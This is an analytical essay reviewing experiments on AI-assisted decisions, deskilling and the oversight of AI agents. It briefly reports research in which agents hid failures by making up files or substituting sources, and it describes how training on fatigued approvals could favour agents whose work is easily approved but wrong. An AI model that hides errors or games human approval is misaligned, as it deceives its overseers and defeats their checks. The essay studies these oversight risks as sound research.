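| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correct AI help against no help | Routine performance |
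| Wrong AI help against no help | Failure performance when the advice is bad |
| Working alone after losing AI help, against never having had it | Failure performance when the help disappears, as in return to manual work |

Most experiments vary only whether people have an AI assistant, not how much it does, so they cannot test whether the gain and the loss grow together.

### Gains and losses in the same decisions

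Many medical trials give some doctors a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and compare their average scores with those of doctors without one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

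These averages mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they combine the first two comparisons. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to separate them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer of an assistant called CORA, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own. This table is calculated from the published counts:

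| | Decisions | Physician correct alone | Physician correct after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

Physicians gained slightly less from correct advice (16 percentage points) than they lost from wrong advice (18 points). They still benefited overall because CORA was right seven times out of eight. If its error rate did not affect how they reacted to its answers, they would benefit as long as it was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. The same calculation gave a threshold of 83 per cent for the pilots in the icing experiment, because wrong advice did them far more harm.

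Physicians made all 110 corrections by adopting CORA's answer. Looking at each question twice does not seem to explain their improvement, because in the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA started out wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second look.

Dermatologists who started with a correct answer kept it 65 per cent of the time when CORA's advice was wrong, and those who started with a wrong answer switched 64 per cent of the time when its advice was correct. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, those figures were 80 and 34 per cent. The dermatologists changed their answers more readily, which helped them when CORA was right and hurt them when it was wrong. They would still have done better by always accepting CORA's answer, which was right in 87.5 per cent of decisions.

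The sources that CORA cited seem to have strongly affected whether physicians kept their own correct answers. Physicians kept them in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for the wrong answer. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomise this perception, and a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been readier to read the source as supporting it.

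The size of the harm depends on the denominator. Physicians switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3 per cent, but that was 35 per cent of the 48 decisions in which they could have made that mistake. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after AI help in 0.6 per cent of observations, and adopted an AI error in 0.2 per cent. These figures suggest that the overall risk with that system is low, but they don't show how well pathologists resist AI errors, because the denominator includes every case in which the AI was right.

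All of these trials compared people's performance with and without AI, and the one by Everett and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's opinion. None compared an assistant that did more of the work with one that did less.

### How much wrong advice costs

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants some tasks that GPT-4 could do well and one that it could not. Consultants with access to GPT-4 worked better and faster on the tasks it could do well, but on the other task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the experiment no longer shows which tasks are risky, but it did show a gain and a loss in the same group of professionals.

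Later studies of wrong AI advice often have no comparison group working without AI. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all participants could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and that each worked through six fictitious cases. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose suggestions were free of errors. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably lowered the scores of those who read them by more than the group average suggests.

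That comparison cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because

accuracy with correct advice − accuracy with wrong advice = gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice

In a hypothetical example, doctors score 75 alone, 85 with correct advice and 70 with wrong advice. The two groups with advice differ by 15 points, but wrong advice lowers scores by only 5 points compared with no advice. The other 10 points are the gain from correct advice.

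A study of mammograms has the same limitation, but the differences it found are so large that much of the effect is probably harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

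| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If correct AI suggestions did no harm, inexperienced radiologists would have been right at most 79.7 per cent of the time without suggestions. Wrong suggestions therefore lowered their accuracy by up to 60 percentage points, and the actual loss depends on how much the correct suggestions had helped. Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

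Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from AI or from other people, and half of the guidance was wrong. Participants were right about 76 per cent of the time with correct guidance and 57 per cent with wrong guidance. Earlier participants who judged the same faces without guidance were right about 72 per cent of the time. By this rough comparison, correct guidance raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and wrong guidance lowered it by 15.

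Participants did not follow "AI" guidance significantly more than "human" guidance, with averages of 48.4 and 46.9 matching answers. The harm may therefore have little to do with AI as such. However, among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart.

Other medical studies found effects in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly increased the chance of a right decision, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without AI. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

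An AI can also do harm without giving a wrong answer. A researcher on a study of chest X-rays told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that when the AI was uncertain, people who saw its prediction were less accurate than people who saw none. Those who saw predictions gave them too little weight in general, and wrongly treated them as independent evidence even though they were based on the same X-rays. An uncertain prediction adds almost no information, so at best it should have made no difference.

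These experiments varied whether the advice was right or who had supposedly given it, but not how much of the decision the AI took over. Most used written cases or single images. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, randomised trials have rarely tested advice that arrives while a doctor is still talking to the patient, when there is less time to check it.

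### Better AI and less careful people

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua also ran an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications. Some had an accurate AI, some a less accurate one, and some none. Collins explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' judgements against real maths scores that were not obvious from the résumés.

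Recruiters with the better AI did worse than recruiters with the weaker one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly, and did not improve with practice. Those with the weaker AI stayed more critical and got better at working with it.

This is a stronger result than people missing more failures when failures are rare, since they can do that and still be more accurate overall. In an invented example, recruiters are right in 90 per cent of cases where the AI is right and in 60 per cent of cases where it is wrong. With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, their accuracy is

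0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5 per cent

If the AI improves to 85 per cent, recruiters do worse overall only if their accuracy on its errors falls from 60 to below 40 per cent:

0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 40 = 82.5 per cent

So a better AI makes people worse only if they become much less careful, and that may not happen often. The fact-checkers that Agarwal and colleagues studied also spent much less time on a statement when the AI was certain, but this barely reduced their accuracy.

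Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy but kept its role the same, so the experiment is evidence about reliability, not the degree of automation. The two may be connected in practice, since people tend to give more work to a system that rarely fails.

People rely less on generative AI after seeing it make mistakes, though perhaps not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The payment rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth.

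| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column, which is not in the paper, assumes that the tool would succeed as often for participants as it had in the demonstration. On that assumption, bids should have fallen by 20 cents between the first row and the last, but they fell by only 6. People also bid too little in every row, and by the most for the most reliable tool. However, they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could.

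Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to deter people more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference (average bids of 23 and 25 cents). Like Dell'Acqua, they varied how often the AI failed, not how much of the work it did. They measured willingness to use the tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who had seen more errors would have been better at catching the next one.

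### Telling chess players where to think or what to play

One experiment did vary how much the AI did, and it is the closest test of the information-action boundary with an AI assistant. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied chess players who got help only at certain critical moments. They describe the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*

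About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the AI flagged a critical position without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In others, it showed the best move in such a position (an "action signal"). In the rest, players had no help. The action signal counts as more automation under the dominance rule because players who see it also learn that the position is critical.

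| | Move with the signal | Later moves without a signal | Overall, against no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention signal | Better | Better | Better |
| Action signal | Better still | More mistakes, and slower | Better |

This is roughly what the boundary hypothesis predicts. The more automated aid helped players more when it gave advice but left them worse prepared for what came next. One participant wrote, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The less automated aid made players think harder, and they went on playing better afterwards.

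The players' skill also mattered. Attention signals gave experts more than 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals, but helped novices less, since a bare warning is of little use to someone who can't work out what to do about it.

The result is encouraging for the hypothesis, but the evidence is limited. The article doesn't give the size of the later decline, which was not large enough to cancel the benefit of the action signals. The AI's advice was also highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong suggested move would mislead players more than a wrong flag. Nor did the experiment test what happens when a critical position gets no flag. In the air traffic control experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people missed the most conflicts when a highlighting aid failed to highlight them, and chess players who wait for a flag could miss critical positions in the same way.

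There is also a rival explanation for the later mistakes, which is that the AI's moves led to harder positions. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a chess engine picks the best move on the assumption that the player will follow it up perfectly. Here is an invented example of two moves, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5:

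| | Expected score with perfect play afterwards | Expected score when a club player continues |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's choice | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Simpler move | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The engine recommends the first move, but the club player would do better with the second. An AI that steps in only once should therefore recommend the move with the highest value in the last column. Narayanan and colleagues estimated those values from large numbers of human games and tested the idea with 20 players in 600 games. Their recommendations improved the results of weak and average players, and did as well as the engine's for strong ones.

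If this explains the later mistakes in the signals experiment, the action signals led players into positions they would have misplayed anyway, rather than making them careless, while players with attention signals chose moves they understood. But the participant's remark about laziness suggests that carelessness was at least part of the cause. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the positions that followed action signals to new players who had received no help. If the new players made just as many mistakes, the positions would explain the mistakes.

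The same thing could happen outside chess. A programmer who accepts a clever solution from an AI may struggle with the next bug, even after reading every line carefully, because the code is hard to follow.

### Working alone after AI is withdrawn

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They removed the help permanently, rather than for a few moves at a time as in chess. In two of the experiments, people worked on fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. After 11 or 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning and everyone did three more problems alone.

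| | Had AI: solved | Never had AI: solved | Had AI: skipped | Never had AI: skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (585 people analysed) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

People with the AI had solved more problems while it was there, so both experiments show a gain followed by a loss. The second experiment gives the better estimate of the loss because it used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach 3 by copying its answers. The researchers kept 97 per cent of the AI group and only 74 per cent of the other group, so the AI group probably included more people who were bad at fractions. The loss was 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, where it was still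 significant.

Some of the AI group had stopped trying, so it is not clear that the group had become less able to do fractions. Skipping could explain about half of the gap in each experiment if the AI group would have solved all the extra problems it skipped, although the difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment. Participants were also paid the same whether or not they solved the problems, while someone whose automation fails at work usually has a stronger reason to keep going.

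The loss also varied with how people had used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI, and those who ignored the AI solved 89 per cent. The loss seems to grow with the amount of help, but people chose how to use the AI, and more capable or motivated people may have been less interested in being given the answers.

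*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gets around this problem by randomising the price of asking. Seventy-five people solved logic puzzles in three phases, and AI was available only in the second. For some it was cheap, for some it was expensive, and the rest had none. People asked more often when it was cheap. This is how much their unaided performance improved from the first phase to the third:

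| AI in the second phase | Improvement in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

The order is consistent with more help doing more harm to later unaided work, but the difference between the top and bottom rows could easily be due to chance (two-tailed p-value of about 0.2). Everyone also improved, so the cheap AI at most slowed learning. The price changed how often people used the AI, not how much it did each time they asked.

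Bastani and colleagues (2025) had high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version designed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot, and 127 per cent higher with the tutor, than without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The shortfall was much smaller for students who had used the tutor.

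The chatbot that gives answers produced a larger loss than the tutor but a smaller gain. If the trade-off held, its gain would have been larger too. The tutor also had teachers' solutions to work from and so made fewer mistakes, which makes the two hard to compare directly. Still, the result shows that an assistant can sometimes do less of the work without lowering routine performance.

Studies of people learning new skills don't agree on whether AI harms them at all. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews three that let people decide how to use it:

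- Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish significantly faster.
- Fan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT to some of 117 people writing essays. Their essays were better, and they learned about as much as the others.
- Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant *raised* later scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The study had 211 participants, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.

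Neither study showed the expected trade-off, since the programmers had only a loss and Contractor and Reyes's participants had only a gain. In both studies, those who used the AI to understand the material kept more of what they had learned than those who let it do the work. The participants chose how to use the AI, so this result could again reflect differences between the people themselves.

These experiments lasted minutes or weeks and mostly tested learners, so they provide little evidence about whether experts lose a skill they already have. The main evidence on that comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per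 cent of those they did without it afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A drop of that size would matter a great deal to patients, and it fits Bainbridge's fear that operators would lose their skills. But nobody randomised which doctors got the AI or when. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Liu and colleagues count the study among the largely correlational evidence for loss of skill. It also compares periods before and after the introduction of only one system, so it can't show whether a more automated one would have caused a larger drop.

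### Comparing more help with less

Five of these experiments compared different versions of AI help with each other:

| Experiment | What differed | Did the AI do more of the work? | Larger gain and larger loss together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess signals | Where to think, or what to play | Yes | Yes, on later moves |
| Mathematics students | Hints, or answers | Yes, but it also made more mistakes | No: smaller gain, larger loss |
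| Logic puzzles | The price of asking | Only because people asked more often | Loss uncertain |
| Recruiters | The AI's accuracy | No | Not tested |
| Diagram tool | The AI's error rate | No | Not tested |

Only the first two experiments provide much evidence about the degree of automation, and their results conflict. The others support the weak reading of the trade-off but can't test the strong one. If doctors gain 16 points from an assistant's correct answers and lose 18 from its wrong ones, a more automated assistant might double both figures, or it might raise only the gain.

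A direct test would compare three groups of similar doctors. Two groups would use different assistants, for example one that only presents the relevant evidence and one that also names a diagnosis, and the third group would have no assistant. Both assistants would make errors on the same cases. Afterwards, all the doctors would work alone.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose doctors are right in 50 per cent of cases when the first assistant errs and in 35 per cent when the second does. Researchers would need about 170 decisions with wrong advice for each assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the assistants erred as rarely as CORA, collecting these would take nearly 1,400 decisions per assistant, and more if each doctor's decisions were related. Planting extra errors would save time, but it would also lead doctors to expect them.

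## Whether the trade-off should hold for AI assistants

Few experiments have varied how much of the work an AI assistant does, so the case for expecting the trade-off still rests mainly on an argument from older automation. It has four premises:

1. AI assistants take over analysing a problem and choosing what to do about it.
2. Users who get this help check the work less.
3. The assistants still make errors.
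4. Users have to catch or repair those errors.

If all four conditions hold, people will sometimes do worse when an assistant errs than if they had worked alone. This is the weak reading of the trade-off. The strong reading holds only if users also check less, or understand less, each time the assistant takes over another part of the work.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to generative AI. The paper points out that generative AI can automate all four stages of a task at once, for untrained people and in any subject, whereas researchers established the effect with trained operators doing a narrow range of tasks. The difference in training is smaller than it sounds, because most of those operators were students with a few hours' practice. But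 the tasks do differ, since students in the spacecraft simulator only had to learn one air supply system, while someone using a chatbot may ask about a rash and then a tenancy agreement.

### Which uses fit the argument

The premises fit some uses of AI much better than others:

| Use | Does the AI analyse or choose? | Does the user have to catch its errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a clause in a long contract | Hardly | Yes, but a wrong clause is easy to spot |
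| Suggesting names for a product | Yes | No, because a bad name costs nothing |
| Proposing a diagnosis to a doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Writing and testing code for a programmer | Yes | Partly, because automatic tests catch some |
| Answering a patient's medical question | Yes | Yes, but the patient often can't |
| Paying refunds without approval | Yes | Nobody checks unless a customer complains |

The argument fits the doctor and the programmer best.

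There is little doubt that AI assistants still make errors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time and fails the other half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no horizon for 99 per cent success, because measuring that would take many more tasks. Models also do badly at some work that has no checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Such work is also hard to review, so errors may be most common where users have the least to check them against.

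The premise that users check less when AI does more of the work has weaker support. In two experiments, recruiters and fact-checkers spent less time on cases when the AI was better or more certain, but neither experiment varied how much of the work the AI did.

### From Bainbridge to AI agents

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, applied Bainbridge's argument to early tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They argued that users had moved from producing work to evaluating it, and that this reduced their situation awareness. In the studies they reviewed, some programmers skimmed generated code. One said that errors were harder to see in generated code because they understood it less well than their own. These findings are good evidence that people can struggle to understand an AI's work, but the loss of situation awareness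 is an inference, mostly from what programmers said about their experience.

The same review also contains evidence against the trade-off's first prediction. In one experiment, programmers using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. In another, copywriters produced worse work when the AI wrote most of the text than when it only gave feedback. More automation made routine work worse in both cases, so there was no gain to weigh against a later loss in failure recovery. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

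*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to agents, claiming that overseeing an agent weakens the skills needed to oversee it. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. In a study the paper cites, experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

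These observations support the premise that users check less, but they don't show that users check less than they should or that checking declines as an agent does more. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment. They infer the long-term decline from older automation, users' own reports and studies of other uses of AI, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays.

The paper also describes a feedback loop that conventional automation lacks. Developers train AI models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading the details, training may favour agents that produce easily approved work over those that produce correct work. An ordinary autopilot doesn't change in response to an inattentive pilot, so this loop could make the trade-off worse for AI than for older systems. The paper explains how the loop could arise but doesn't show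 that it has.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but not why people would fail to adapt.

### More work than a person can check

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour task would take a skilled person more than three working days, and a reviewer may receive all of that work at once.

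Suppose a reviewer has two hours and can read code five times as fast as a skilled programmer writes it. They can review ten hours' worth of work, which is all of a one-hour task but only 37 per cent of a 27-hour one. An error at a random point in the longer task then has a 63 per cent chance of going unread, even if the reviewer never loses concentration. The amount of work an agent hands over at once may therefore matter more than its degree of automation, which does not measure that amount.

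The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put this figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR also describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long as the figures from OpenAI and Google for their own internal work. Many people will therefore hand over much shorter tasks, which they can still review in full.

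### Errors that look like finished work

An autopilot usually sounds an alarm when it disconnects, but a chatbot can present a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files or replacing a source they could not reach. They also cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

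The 2014 meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns, so it is more relevant to an AI service going offline than to one giving wrong answers. The icing study suggests that more automation makes things worse when the advice is wrong, but the spacecraft simulator experiments do not. Failures are probably more harmful when errors are unannounced, but the added harm may be the same for more and less automated assistants.

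### Time to review, and other checkers

In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) asked how far research on aircraft and nuclear plants applies to office work. They reviewed 52 articles and noted that the field concentrates on sensing and physical control, often in emergencies. If lost awareness is harmful mainly because people have no time to rebuild it, the trade-off should be weaker in office work. A programmer who has lost track of an agent's changes can often read them the next morning, while a pilot who has lost track of the autopilot may have only seconds to recover.

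But the extra time only helps if people use it, and approval fatigue suggests that many won't. It helps more with drafts than with actions, since reviewing a deletion the next day can't prevent it. Extra time also can't replace lost knowledge. Vu and colleagues warn that staff may forget how a process works once software runs it, which makes them depend on the software even more.

The agent may also correct its own errors without the user's help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines how agents do this on desktop and web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. A user who steps in immediately may interrupt a correction already under way, so checking less often is sometimes sensible.

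A second AI can also check the agent's work. Suppose a person catches 60 per cent of an agent's errors, and their employer adds an AI checker that catches 80 per cent. Even if the person then stops checking completely and no longer serves as a safeguard, uncaught errors fall from 40 in 100 to 20. Uncaught errors fall in this way whenever the checker catches a larger share than the person did.

This calculation depends on the checker catching errors that the agent misses. If both misunderstand a customer's request in the same way, c is close to zero for that error, and only the person could have caught it. The layered air traffic control aids had the same weakness.

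### Choosing the degree with each request

The user of an AI assistant decides how much it does each time they make a request, whereas an autopilot's designers largely make that decision. Depending on the prompt, one chatbot can cover most of the spectrum of decision aids that Holmberg and colleagues describe.

Users of AI assistants can choose how much of their work to automate. This could weaken the trade-off, because they can keep the parts they most need to understand. It could also strengthen the trade-off, if they mostly hand over the parts they understand least. Letting users choose also makes the trade-off harder to study, because an experiment has to assign the degree of automation instead of leaving it to participants.

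### When the person could not have done the task

The harm from an AI's error also depends on how well the person would have done alone. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of very difficult cases in a simulation, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Physicians who could consult references were right on 36 per cent. Park (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네*, gives 22 per cent for physicians without references. The report also cites an objection that these physicians were generalists, while specialists or teams normally handle such cases.

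The study compared the system with physicians and did not test them together, so it can't show how many of its errors a physician would catch. But it gives a rough idea of how much those errors could cost someone who always accepted its answers. Suppose that the physician's chance of being right is the same whether or not the system is right:

| | Physician right on 36% of cases alone | Person right on 95% of cases alone |
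|---|---|---|
| Correct answers gained per 100 cases | 0.83 × 64 ≈ 53 | 0.83 × 5 ≈ 4 |
| Correct answers lost per 100 cases | 0.17 × 36 ≈ 6 | 0.17 × 95 ≈ 16 |

The physician's loss is probably smaller than 6, because cases that are hard for the system are likely to be hard for physicians too. The hypothetical second column shows that the same system would do more harm than good to someone already very skilled at the task.

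People who can't do a task unaided have little skill to lose, which makes the trade-off weaker for them. They are also unlikely to catch the errors that remain. A hospital that wants physicians to act as a safeguard on such cases needs evidence that they can recognise a wrong diagnosis, and their scores when working alone give little reason to think they can.

### Opposed predictions for a coding agent

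Programming is a good place to test the trade-off, because programmers can do the work themselves and researchers can check the results. Here are four arrangements for dealing with a bug report:

| Version | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Diagnosis | Finds the relevant code and explains the cause |
| Proposal | Does the same, and writes a fix for the programmer to apply |
| Agent | Does the same, but also applies and tests the fix, then asks for approval |

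Each version includes everything in the one above it, so the dominance rule ranks all four. If the trade-off carries over to AI, the results should differ from those expected if time to review protects programmers:

| Measure | Trade-off carries over | Time to review protects programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed per week | Rises with each version | Rises with each version |
| Correct fixes when the AI is wrong | Fall with each version | Similar in all versions |
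| Bugs fixed by hand when the AI is unavailable | Fall with each version | Similar in all versions |
| Correct answers about how the software works | Fall with each version | Similar in all versions |

The information-action boundary suggests another possibility, that diagnosis does little harm but performance drops once the AI proposes a fix. But the spacecraft simulator results suggest that performance might drop only when the AI applies the fix itself.

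### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers could randomly assign professional programmers to the four versions and have them work for several months on real software, using a copy that no customer uses. The AI would be as reliable as possible for the first few weeks. Then it would attribute one bug to the wrong part of the program. Programmers with the diagnosis version would see only the wrong explanation, while the proposal and agent versions would also include a fix based on it. Programmers without AI would get the same bug report.

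Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, called "canaries", to check whether overseers are still paying attention. In this experiment, the wrong fix would have to pass the automatic tests so that they don't catch it before the programmers can. Most programmers would also need to be able to find the real cause unaided, because otherwise they would have little performance to lose. Later, the researchers would switch off the AI without warning and give everyone the same bugs to fix by hand.

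Like other tests of a first failure, the experiment would need many people. Suppose 70 per cent of programmers find the real cause with one version and 50 per cent with another. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference requires about 93 people per version, or 372 across all four versions. Giving half of each group a tight deadline would test whether having time to review protects them. But detecting whether the deadline changes the effect of automation by the same 20 percentage points would take about four times as many people.

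The strong reading would gain support if programmers with the agent fixed the most bugs in normal work but did worst on the planted error, with the diagnosis and proposal groups in between. If all three AI groups did equally badly on the planted error, and worse than programmers without AI, only the weak reading would gain support. Even then, the agent could be the best choice if its errors were rare and minor enough.

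The researchers would have to use the same AI model throughout, because a better one could change both the routine output and how carefully people checked it. At the rate METR reports, time horizons more than triple in six months, so the model would be out of date by the end. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would show whether the differences between the versions still held.
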